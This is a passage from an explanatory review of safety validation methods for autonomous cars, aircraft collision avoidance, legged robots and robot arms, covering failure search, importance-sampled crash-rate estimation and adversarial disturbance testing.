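Another way to get variety is to sample failures in proportion to how likely they are, instead of looking for the single most likely one. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) did this for a simulated car crossing an intersection with one other vehicle. They trained a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples step by step, to produce sequences of sensor errors. They repeatedly simulated the sequences, selected those that came closest to a collision and trained the network further on them.

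To find the true range of failures, they also ran random simulations for three weeks on a computer cluster. When the other vehicle came from the south, 707.2 million simulations produced 1,028 collisions, while 21% of the diffusion model's samples for that direction caused a collision. For the other three directions, between 0.5% and 1.6% of its samples did, still well above the rate in random simulation.

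The *coverage* measure runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the generated failures include most of the true variety. The model's coverage ranged from 0.43 to 0.90, compared with 0.24 to 0.48 for an older method, which found no collisions from the south. At 0.43, the model still missed much of the variety. Measuring coverage also requires a large set of true failures, which would be impractical to collect for a car that fails a thousand times less often.

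Work from 2026 has focused on whether the crashes are avoidable. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replay each crash with the attacking vehicle on the same path, but replace the tested car's driver with a model of the "careful and competent" human in a UN regulation on automated lane keeping. They attribute the crash to the tested car only if this reference driver would have avoided it. By this standard, the tested car was at fault in 88.7% of the crashes from their generator, CARS, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three earlier generators.

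The percentage depends on the choice of reference driver. Two other models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and the tested car was at fault under all three in 73.8% of crashes. The reference driver can brake but can't steer around an obstacle, so the test may classify some avoidable crashes as unavoidable. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is one reason the figure fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. They tested only attacks by one vehicle at a time and included no pedestrians or cyclists.

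*SaFeR* (2026) deals with avoidability earlier, while the program is generating the traffic. It estimates which situations the tested car could escape from and restricts the other vehicles to behavior that leaves the car able to avoid a crash. This should prevent inevitable crashes as long as the estimate is right.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026) also reports how many of its crashes were avoidable, and measures variety by the average distance between pairs of scenarios. That average can be higher for a less varied set of crashes. If each scenario is a point on a line from 0 to 1, ten crashes spread evenly along the line have an average distance of 0.41. Five identical crashes at each end have an average distance of 0.56, even though the search has found only two different crashes.

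*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines many simulations with a small number of tests on the target system to allow for the gap between simulation and reality. The method uses the target tests to correct the simulator's predictions of risk, then picks the next tests from situations that look both risky and different from those already tried. It found up to twice as many failures as random testing and other search methods. In two of the four tasks, though, the "target" was another simulation, so those results don't show that the correction works on real hardware.

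### Why an empty search doesn't prove safety

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the ACAS X search ended without a near collision. Lee and colleagues say they can't tell in each case whether none was possible from the starting conditions or the algorithm missed one. When they gave the algorithm more computing time, it found near collisions in more encounters, so some of the shorter searches had missed them. Estimating a failure rate takes a different kind of sampling, because the algorithm doesn't draw its runs independently. So 2,000 runs without a near collision don't show that the rate is below 3/2,000.

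Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that the likeliest failure provides a kind of bound, because no other failure is more likely. This holds only if the algorithm has found the likeliest failure, and they acknowledge that it can get stuck on a less likely one. Even a correct bound applies to each route to a collision separately. If the likeliest route has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the total chance of a collision is about 0.5%.

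The search also covers only what the simulator can produce. In the ACAS X tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always obeyed advisories after a fixed delay, so the algorithm could never have found a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the advisory.

Proving that a system has no failures generally requires *formal verification*, which analyses a mathematical model of the system and covers every possible case. Testing a system without examining its internals could take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of runs to prove the same thing, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020). But formal verification is hard to apply to large systems, so engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of the system, and the proof then covers only the simplified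 model or that part.

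## Estimating crash rates from deliberately dangerous traffic

Adaptive stress testing finds likely ways for a system to fail, but a regulator also wants to know how often a self-driving car will crash. Crashes are so rare that measuring their rate in ordinary traffic takes an enormous amount of driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the rate from far fewer miles, which is to surround the car with simulated traffic that behaves dangerously much more often than real traffic does, and then correct the estimate for the extra danger.

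### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research institute RAND, calculated how much ordinary driving would be enough. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The reasoning is the same as for a robot arm's run of attempts without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than human drivers, it has to drive so many miles, n, that a car with exactly the human rate would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

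(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the same calculation would require about 435 million miles. A car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

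Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. Crashes of all kinds are more common, at 190 reported per 100 million miles, so measuring their rate with the same precision would take 51 million miles. A large fleet could drive that far, but if the developer changed the software in the meantime, the earlier miles would be evidence about an older version.

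### Making danger common and counting it for less

Testers can't get a crash rate just by running a list of dangerous scenarios, because, as *TeraSim* (2025) explains, the scenarios don't occur in the same proportions as on real roads. *Importance sampling* is a statistical technique that corrects for this. Let x stand for one test drive, including everything the other vehicles do. Let p(x) be its probability in normal traffic and q(x) its probability in the altered traffic of the test. After n drives in altered traffic, the estimate is

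crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ C(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where C is 1 if the drive ended in a crash and 0 if it didn't. The ratio p/q is the drive's *weight*. If the tester made a drive 1,000 times as likely as it is in normal traffic, it counts for a thousandth.

For example, suppose a car crashes only when another driver cuts in at very close range, which happens on one trip in a million. Feng and colleagues aim for an estimate within 30% at 90% confidence, which takes about 30 crashes ((1.645/0.3)² ≈ 30). Observing that many in normal traffic would take about 30 million trips. If the tester makes the cut-in happen on 1% of trips, each crash has a weight of 0.000001/0.01 = 0.0001. In 10,000 trips there should be about 100 crashes, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0001/10,000, or one in a million. About 3,000 trips would be enough to meet the 30% target.

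This example is easy because the tester knows the one manoeuvre that causes a crash. In real traffic, many vehicles choose a manoeuvre every moment, and the weight of a drive is the product of one factor per choice. Suppose a driver normally picks between two manoeuvres with equal probability and the test changes this to 60:40. After 300 such choices, the average squared weight is about 200,000 times the square of the average weight. A few drives would then carry almost all of the total weight, making the estimate useless.

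Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, dealt with this by making only sparse changes to normal traffic. Any unchanged choice has the same probability in p and q, so its factor is 1.

### Training on critical moments only

The 2023 method keeps these sparse changes and trains a neural network to control when they occur. Every tenth of a second, the software scores each possible manoeuvre of each nearby vehicle by multiplying the manoeuvre's probability in normal traffic by a rough estimate of the chance that it would cause a crash. The software picks the most threatening vehicle, and the network sets the probability ε that this vehicle makes the dangerous manoeuvre. The vehicle's other manoeuvres share the remaining 1 − ε in their usual proportions, and all other vehicles drive normally.

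Suppose a vehicle normally has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at some moment, and the network sets ε to 0.1. If the vehicle cuts in, the drive's weight is multiplied by 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If it doesn't, the factor is 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11.

Training this network is hard because almost nothing that happens in traffic affects the chance of a crash. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the difficulty to this rarity, combined with the huge number of possible traffic situations. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network using every moment of every drive, so the few useful moments get lost in noise. *Dense reinforcement learning* removes the moments when no manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles would noticeably change the chance of a crash, and joins the rest together. On a simulated two-lane highway, this removed 95.7% of drives completely and 99.78%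 of all time steps.

Feng and colleagues first tried this on a simpler problem, in which a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and was rewarded for each crash it caused. The network learned to cause more crashes when it trained only on critical moments, but made no progress when the same algorithm trained it on all the data. They prove that removing truly irrelevant moments leaves the average training signal unchanged and doesn't increase its noise. Their claim that the noise falls by about 99.3% also assumes that the signal is about equally noisy at critical and uncritical moments, which they defend only for the early stage of training.

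The estimate of the crash rate has to be precise, so the main network can't be trained just to cause as many crashes as possible. Its reward is instead zero for a drive without a crash and negative for a drive with one, and the penalty is larger if the crash has a large weight. The network could get a perfect score by avoiding crashes, so Feng and colleagues generated the training drives with a fixed rule that makes the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time at critical moments. The network can't prevent the crashes in these drives, so it can reduce the penalty only by making them more likely in its own version of the traffic, which lowers their weights. When the researchers let the network generate its own training drives, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate.

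### The speed-up, and how well the estimates agree

The table shows how many drives each kind of traffic needs for an estimate within 30%.

| Test | Normal traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
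| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the first of these tests, the altered traffic cut the distance from 76 million km to about 36,000 km. This speed-up doesn't count the time spent training the traffic, which Feng and colleagues did on 500 processor cores. The same trained traffic again made testing about 1,000 times as fast as normal traffic for a second simulated car, without retraining, so several tests can share one round of training.

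Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent in the altered traffic as in the normal traffic, but the speed-up was only 2,100-fold because the crashes had uneven weights. If every crash had the same weight, 30 crashes would be enough, as in the cut-in example. The 91,000 drives contain about 290 crashes, so the uneven weights made the test roughly ten times as long.

To check the estimate, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic and got a matching rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives. That is only about 37 crashes, so the benchmark is uncertain by about 27% either way, and a bias of 10 or 20% in the new method could easily go unnoticed. They also report agreement for each of four types of crash, but this is a weak test because each type accounts for only some of the 37 crashes.

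### A real car among virtual ones

In the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on two empty tracks in Michigan while a simulator surrounded it with virtual vehicles. The paper's claim that the method is up to 100,000 times as fast comes from these runs.

That figure is a misleading measure of the method. Feng and colleagues used a simplified model of normal traffic on the tracks because the full model would still have required around 10,000 laps, which they considered too much work for an academic group. Needing 10,000 laps instead of ten million would be a speed-up of about 1,000 times, in line with the simulations. The track estimates also have no independent check, because nobody could drive 25 million laps in normal traffic for comparison.

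The simulator also sent the virtual vehicles' positions to the car by radio, so the runs tested how the car planned and steered, but not whether its cameras and lidar would have detected the other vehicles.

### Errors in the model of normal traffic

Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the crash rate in their simulated normal traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as simulated ones, the estimate will be about a third of the true rate. More test drives would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct this error.

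The rarest driving behavior matters most for estimating crash rates and is the hardest to learn from recordings of ordinary driving. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) compared two models of how much drivers deviate from their usual behavior. A bell curve, which makes large deviations extremely rare, gave crash rates far below the real ones, but the rates were statistically indistinguishable from real ones for both human drivers and automated cars when the model used a power law, which makes large deviations less rare.

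Another way to get realistic crash rates is to add human mistakes to the simulation. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make simulated drivers occasionally overlook one of their six nearest neighbours for a while. The researchers then adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of simulated crashes resembles real crash records.

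The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in this simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and presents the match as confirmation that the traffic is realistic. But the researchers had tuned the model to crash data, which partly explains the close agreement. The Michigan figure is also a statewide average, while the simulation reproduces one small urban test site, where the true rate might be quite different.

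### Rare crashes with large weights

An estimate can look precise while it is badly wrong. In the earlier example, 100 crashes in 10,000 trips each had a weight of 0.0001, which gave an estimate of one in a million. But the car might also crash in a second way that the tester didn't make more common. If one such crash turns up with a weight of 0.05, it counts for as much as 500 of the others, and the estimate jumps to six in a million. Until that happens, the estimate seems to have settled at one in a million.

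*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this for importance sampling. If the altered distribution misses an important region where failures occur, the estimate will tend to be too low, and the error calculated from the data will probably still look small. Owen (2018) writes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

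Feng and colleagues' design limits this problem but doesn't remove it. The network can only set ε between 0.001 and 0.999, so every manoeuvre that is possible in the traffic model stays possible in the test. But when ε is 0.999 and the vehicle makes a manoeuvre other than the expected one, that choice multiplies the weight by up to about 1,000, so a crash that follows could dominate the estimate.

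Crashes that need two drivers to make mistakes at once are also a problem, because the method makes only one vehicle dangerous at a time. In the simpler experiment with eight controlled vehicles, three of them boxed the car in and caused a crash. The main method would leave at least some of those three vehicles' moves to chance.

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples. Better bounds would show more clearly how far to trust an estimate under a given model of the world, but they wouldn't correct errors in the model.

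### Crashes that the model can't produce

A situation with zero probability in the model of normal traffic gets zero weight, so it adds nothing to the estimate however often it occurs on real roads. Feng and colleagues modelled vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather, for example. Their simulated vehicles could brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a modern car can manage on a dry road. The test therefore can't include a crash that happens only because the driver ahead brakes as hard as possible.

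Real crash records are one source of missing situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) introduces CrashSim, which looks up real crashes that resemble the current traffic scene and uses them to guide the simulated vehicles. This could make generated crashes more realistic, though crash records don't include the kinds of crashes only self-driving cars would have.

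### Autoware's crash rate in later tests

In the main follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) from the same Michigan group tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the urban track from the 2023 study. After about 3,500 laps, they estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Part II, from October 2026, gives the same crash rate, number of laps and computing time (936 hours), so it appears to report the same experiment rather than a replication.

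The comparison with human drivers is rough, because the simulation counts even collisions below 5 mph, while many minor human crashes are never reported to the police. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that would roughly double the number of human crashes, but Autoware's crash rate would still be about 500 times as high as the human rate. The tests also gave Autoware the exact positions of all other vehicles, and perception errors would probably have raised its crash rate.

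This result provides little evidence of how well importance sampling works for rare events. A car that crashes every 330 miles would have about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles of normal traffic, which an ordinary simulation could cover. The method is most useful for a car that is nearly as safe as a human driver or safer.

The newer estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 track test. Feng and colleagues' figure of 21 million laps for normal traffic at Mcity implies about 1.4 crashes per million laps. Unless a lap was shorter than about half a mile, the newer estimate is more than 1,000 times as high. Both the software and the traffic model had changed, and the published results don't separate their effects. If the traffic model accounts for much of the gap, a crash rate from this method means little without a description of the traffic used.

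The tests were more clearly useful for finding faults. At a small roundabout, Autoware tried to plan a path around a vehicle that had edged in and got stuck. Liu and colleagues reported the bug, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In another case, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection on a green light because it predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would keep going.

The group also ran Autoware through 14 set driving tasks, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. It passed six tasks in each of the 2025 and 2026 papers, but not the same six. In 2025 it passed the unprotected left turn and failed the cut-in, and in 2026 it did the reverse. The selection of test cases for some tasks, including these two, changed between the papers. But Autoware also went from passing to failing the roundabout merge, for which both papers list 40 cases.

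A Tesla with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten cases it attempted on the real track, five for each of two tasks. The researchers didn't estimate its crash rate.

Liu and colleagues propose that an independent body should run both kinds of test before companies deploy self-driving cars on a large scale. They write that no systematic testing programme of this kind exists as of October 2026. The US Department of Transportation partly funded their work but hasn't endorsed its conclusions.

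## Adversarial disturbances to walking robots

A walking robot has to cope with pushes, slippery floors and sensor errors. Even if it survives thousands of random disturbances, a few seconds of small, well-timed ones may make it fall. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, trained a neural network to find such disturbances. The ones it found destabilised a four-legged robot on flat ground, even though the robot's controller was one of the most robust of its time.

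### What a walking controller receives and outputs

Shi and colleagues attacked two learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The simpler one receives 48 numbers at every time step. Three are the command (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate), three give the direction of gravity relative to the body, and six give the body's velocity and rate of rotation. The other 36 are the angles, speeds and previous target angles of the twelve joints. The controller outputs a new target angle for each joint, and a conventional control loop turns these into motor torques.

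The second controller, the *Miki policy*, also receives 208 height measurements of the surrounding ground and 85 numbers about the robot's recent movements and stepping rhythm. Team CERBERUS used the policy when it won the Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot contest organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

Engineers train these controllers by trial and error in simulation, rewarding them mostly for following commands. Simulated floors and motors never match real ones exactly, so engineers randomly vary the friction, terrain, sensor noise and pushes during training, a technique called *domain randomisation*. A controller that works across all these variations is more likely to work on the real robot.

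### Why random disturbances miss some falls

Random pushes largely cancel out. If 25 equal pushes each go left or right at random, one direction typically gets about five more than the other, whereas an attacker can aim all 25 in the same direction.

The order of the pushes also matters. Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed in a particular one of eight directions at each of ten successive moments. Random pushes would match the whole sequence about once in a billion attempts (8¹⁰). A real controller probably has many dangerous sequences, so random pushes would find one more often than that, but 1,000 trials could still be far too few.

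The effect of a push depends on how abruptly it is applied as well as on its force. According to *Standing Tall* (2025), a standing controller for the humanoid robot Digit withstands abrupt pushes of up to 207.4 newtons (N) but gradual ones only up to 28.8 N.

### A network that learns to trip the robot

The attacking network, or *adversary*, receives the same inputs as the controller and chooses new disturbances at every step. Its training maximises

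E[Σ γᵗ(−Aₜ + rₜ)] − λ × ‖θ₁‖ × ‖θ₂‖ × …

Here Aₜ is 1 for every step t at which the robot hasn't failed, so the adversary loses a point for each step the robot survives. The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The bonus rₜ helps the adversary learn from attacks that almost work. With the weights that Shi and colleagues used to cause falls, it is

rₜ = 0.1g + 0.05(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5 × Σ max(0, |τⱼ|/τ_lim,ⱼ − 1),

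where g is −1 for an upright robot and rises as it tips over, ωₓ and ω_y are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, and τⱼ is the torque in joint j, with τ_lim,ⱼ as its limit.

The last term of the objective is a penalty that keeps the attack smooth. The θs are the weights in each layer of the adversary, and the product of their sizes limits how sharply its output can change when its input changes. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the adversary's output jumped back and forth between its largest positive and negative values, which real sensor errors rarely do.

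Shi and colleagues also set hard limits on the adversary, based on field experience. Against the Miki policy, the adversary could command speeds of up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis and turns of up to 0.5 radians per second. It could add an error of up to 3° to each angle of the robot's estimated orientation and apply forces of up to 15 N to the feet, about 3% of the weight of a 50 kg robot. Each value could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so it took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to the maximum.

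This objective contains no probabilities, unlike the one used to search for the most likely failure of ACAS X. Any sequence within the limits is allowed, however unlikely.

The choice of reward made a large difference. A common alternative is to reward the adversary for lowering the controller's own reward, but when Shi and colleagues tried this, the robot never fell. They explain that a fall gives a reward of zero, while bad walking keeps adding penalties, so the adversary did better by making the robot walk badly without falling.

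### Falls in simulation

Using the simpler controller, the robot had to walk forward at 0.4 m/s on flat ground while forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis pushed its body. Shi and colleagues tried four standard tests: a constant push of random size, random pushes that changed every two seconds, maximum pushes whose direction changed randomly every two seconds, and a single 0.2-second impact. None of these caused a failure in 1,000 trials, but the learned adversary made the robot fail every time.

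This comparison favours the adversary because, unlike the random tests, it could change the force at every control step. A random test with equally fast changes would have been a fairer control. The controller had also not been trained against random pushes. Shi and colleagues did train a similar controller with random forces of up to 100 N that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same maximum force still made that controller fall, although it withstood larger forces than a version without the training.

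The Miki policy was harder to defeat. Adversaries that could use only one kind of disturbance (commands, orientation errors or forces) all failed within the limits, while those that combined any two or all three succeeded. Testing each kind separately would therefore have found no weakness.

The method also works against controllers that don't use neural networks. In simulation, it defeated a conventional controller that plans the movements of another four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, using an explicit model of the robot's physics.

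### The attack on a real robot

Shi and colleagues couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately on hardware, so they attacked the real ANYmal only through its commands and its estimated orientation. On flat ground, the robot lost its balance with orientation errors of up to 3°, and an early stop prevented it from hitting the floor, but it stayed up with errors of up to 2°. The simulation gave the same result at both limits.

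This agreement is good evidence that the weakness wasn't just a fault of the simulator. But Shi and colleagues don't report how many times they repeated each attack, so the threshold between 2° and 3° is approximate.

They also used motion-capture cameras to measure the usual error in the robot's orientation estimate. On a flat indoor floor, the error peaked at almost 3°, and such errors tend to grow on slippery or uneven ground. The size of the attack was therefore realistic. The measurement doesn't show how often errors would follow the attack's pattern and coincide with the wrong commands.

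### Retraining on the attacks

Shi and colleagues then trained the Miki policy further in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of cases. They kept this share low because too many attacks can make a controller overcautious.

New adversarial attacks did not make the robot fall when it used the retrained controller, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. On the real robot, the retrained controller withstood the new attacks while an operator added pushes. It also kept its balance better than the original controller on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress. Retraining barely affected normal walking. Across four simulated terrains, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by at most 0.008 m/s.

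Retraining may fix only the weakness that the adversary found. In an experiment with the simpler controller, the first adversary could push the robot to only one side. After retraining, a new adversary that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it to the other side.

As with the ACAS X search, finding no failure doesn't prove the robot is safe, and each training run tends to settle on one kind of attack. Shi and colleagues got more variety by changing the weights in the bonus, which produced attacks that made the robot hit its own leg or overload a knee motor. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) instead searches for a varied set of terrains that make simulated robots fail.

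### Is a coordinated attack realistic?

The adversary coordinates the robot's sensor errors with its commands and the pushes it receives, and varies the noise depending on which foot is in the air. Nothing in a real building does this, so a robot that falls only under such an attack might work for years without falling.

The main reply is that chance will eventually produce some of the same sequences if enough robots work for long enough. Suppose a dangerous sequence has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in any hour. A thousand hours of testing would have only a 0.1% chance of including it, but a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 3,000 hours a year would encounter it about three times a year. If the chance were one in a trillion, though, fixing the weakness would hardly matter. Shi and colleagues don't estimate this probability.

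There is better evidence that disturbances occur together. *SafeFall* (2025) identifies six causes of failure from experiments with a humanoid robot and reports that real falls usually involve several at once, such as a foot slipping while commands arrive late. This finding supports attacking several inputs at once, but not timing the attacks as precisely as the adversary does.

Human testers can't easily replace the adversary either. Shi and colleagues asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simpler controller in simulation. Each had five minutes and could use joysticks to push the robot and change its commands. Only three succeeded, with average times to a fall of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. An adversary needed 1.38 seconds, even though it could change its output only five times a second and couldn't observe the joints. The adversary had far more practice than the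 volunteers, so the comparison mainly shows that a short manual test can easily miss a serious weakness.

### A humanoid trained against an adversary

If the adversary exposes weaknesses that matter in practice, training against it should also help when nobody is attacking the robot. *Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2026) tested this on the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. Its adversary alters the controller's inputs and outputs. A penalty for each intervention teaches the adversary to attack only at vulnerable moments, such as when the robot moves from flat ground onto stairs.

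Random and learned disturbances had the same limits in this study, so the comparison is fairer than in Shi and colleagues' four tests. The table gives success rates in simulation.

| Training | Random disturbances | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Replacing random training with adversarial training raised the real robot's success rate from 54% to 90% on slopes and from 47% to 84% on stairs. The gains on gravel, sand and grass were smaller. Averaged over the five terrains, success rose from 65% to 90%. In a two-minute dance, the robot lost its balance after 65 seconds with random training but finished with adversarial training.

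These results are the most useful for answering the objection, because the terrain wasn't designed to trip the robot, but their precision is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe five groups of ten trials on each terrain, so every success rate should be a multiple of 2%, but five of the ten published rates are odd numbers. The adversarial training also began with an already trained controller, so some of the gain may come from extra training. Still, the differences on slopes and stairs are too large to be due to chance if each rate is based on about 50 trials.

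Training with an attack at every step worked less well. The resulting controllers did worse in undisturbed conditions than those trained with random disturbances, which is the overcaution that Shi and colleagues had tried to avoid.

### Blocked cameras, kicks and shoves

Shi and colleagues didn't attack the Miki policy's measurements of the ground, but they expect those to be vulnerable too. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related weakness on a real Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a depth camera. They covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it and blurred its images. Their controller detects unreliable images and switches to walking by feel, and they report that the robot stayed stable under severe disturbance.

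In simulations with strongly corrupted images, the controller crossed five kinds of ordinary terrain in 95% to 100% of attempts. A version that had never learned to walk without terrain data always failed. A version that had learned to do so but couldn't ignore bad images succeeded in 73% to 96% of attempts, which suggests that most of the benefit came from learning to walk blind. Wang and colleagues left out gaps and high platforms, which a robot can't cross safely without seeing them. They also chose the corruptions themselves, and a learned adversary might find worse ones.

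Most recent tests still use disturbances that the researchers chose. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures of a four-legged robot in 200 trials each of a 50 N push, a sudden loss of friction, a 0.3-second loss of perception and a 10 cm drop. By the rule of three, each result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%. That limit applies only to the disturbance tested.

Push tests on hardware are also hard to compare. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that a real four-legged robot withstood steady sideways pulls of 25 to 40 N and sudden shoves of 85 to 100 N, which almost always toppled it under other controllers. Comparing shoves between studies also requires knowing how long each lasted. Results can also depend on the direction of the push. Across more than 300 pushes in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for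 Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), the two-legged robot Bolt generally withstood those to its back and sides better than those to its front.

Researchers have proposed ways to standardise the pushes used to test legged robots. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (2024) uses a weight on a rope to apply a set force for a set time to a standing robot. Learned attacks exploit the timing of a push within a walking robot's stride. *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023) explains that hitting a walking robot at a chosen point in its stride is much harder than pushing a standing one.

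Some newer tests measure whether a robot can get up after a fall. In *ReLoco* (2026), researchers disturbed a standing humanoid 47 times. It stayed up five times, fell and recovered 34 times, and went into hardware protection eight times. The success rate is 100% if those eight trials are excluded and 83% if they are counted as failures. The researchers didn't control the force of their kicks and pushes, and they acknowledge that the trials don't establish how large a force the robot can recover from.

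A robot can get up after a fall and still be damaged. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) describes tests in which people pushed a Unitree G1 over on flat ground, off a platform and onto stairs. A controller without vision sometimes got the robot back on its feet after its upper body had hit the ground or stairs unsafely. Those falls would count as successes if the only measure were whether the robot got up.

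### Falls that the simulator can't produce

*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes a fall that an adversary trained in simulation would have missed. A controller for Digit walked backwards in simulation, but the real robot fell whenever it tried. The simulated robot still didn't fall after the researchers adjusted the simulator to match recordings from the real robot. The recordings contained no successful backward walking to learn from, and controllers retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way.

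Engineers can sometimes add the missing condition to training. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) tested 15 controllers on a real Unitree Go2 crossing a vibrating bridge. Those trained on simulated oscillating ground did significantly better than those trained on rigid ground, although none had trained on the bridge itself.

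## Predicting a robot arm's failures without running the robot

Stress testing a physical arm is slow because somebody has to rearrange the scene and supervise every trial. A conventional simulator runs faster, but making one that looks like a particular laboratory can take months. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting failures from images recorded in ordinary conditions instead. "Red teaming" means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. The paper's tool, RoboART, edits the images to show a changed condition, then measures how much the edited images differ from the policy's training images. The work comes from Google DeepMind, which later built a system that generates whole videos of a policy at work.

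### How RoboART makes a prediction

RoboART needs the policy, its success rate in nominal conditions, and images from the first moment of recorded attempts. It works in four steps:

1. The tester describes a change, such as "add a person close to the table". An image editor, Imagen 3, produces four edited versions of each image.
2. A model that reads both images and text, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picks the most accurate version or discards all four.
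3. RoboART runs each edited image through the policy's network and extracts its *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the image inside the network. It gives the image an anomaly score according to how far this embedding is from those of training images.
4. The predicted success rate is the share of edited images with scores no higher than a threshold.

If φ(o) is the embedding of an edited image o, and φ(oᵢ) that of a training image, the basic anomaly score is

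s(o) = the smallest value, over all training images i, of 1 − φ(o)·φ(oᵢ) / (‖φ(o)‖ × ‖φ(oᵢ)‖).

This is the *cosine distance* to the nearest training image. It is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens. In their experiments, Majumdar and colleagues average the distances to the nearest five or ten training images.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the nearest training image was at (4, 3). An edited image at (3, 4) would score 1 − (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.04, and one at (0, 5) would score 1 − 15/25 = 0.40. The embeddings in the experiments had 512 numbers for one policy and about 264,000 for the other.

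The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method for setting cut-offs with a known rate of false alarms. The scores of n unedited images kept out of training are sorted from lowest to highest, and the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × R, rounded up, where R is the policy's nominal success rate. With R = 0.65 and n = 70, this is the 47th score. The remaining 23 images, or 33%, score higher, roughly matching the policy's 35% failure rate.

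Suppose this threshold is 0.10. Then the edited image that scored 0.04 counts as normal, and the one that scored 0.40 counts as an anomaly. If 88 of 100 edited images of a raised table are anomalies, RoboART predicts a success rate of 12%.

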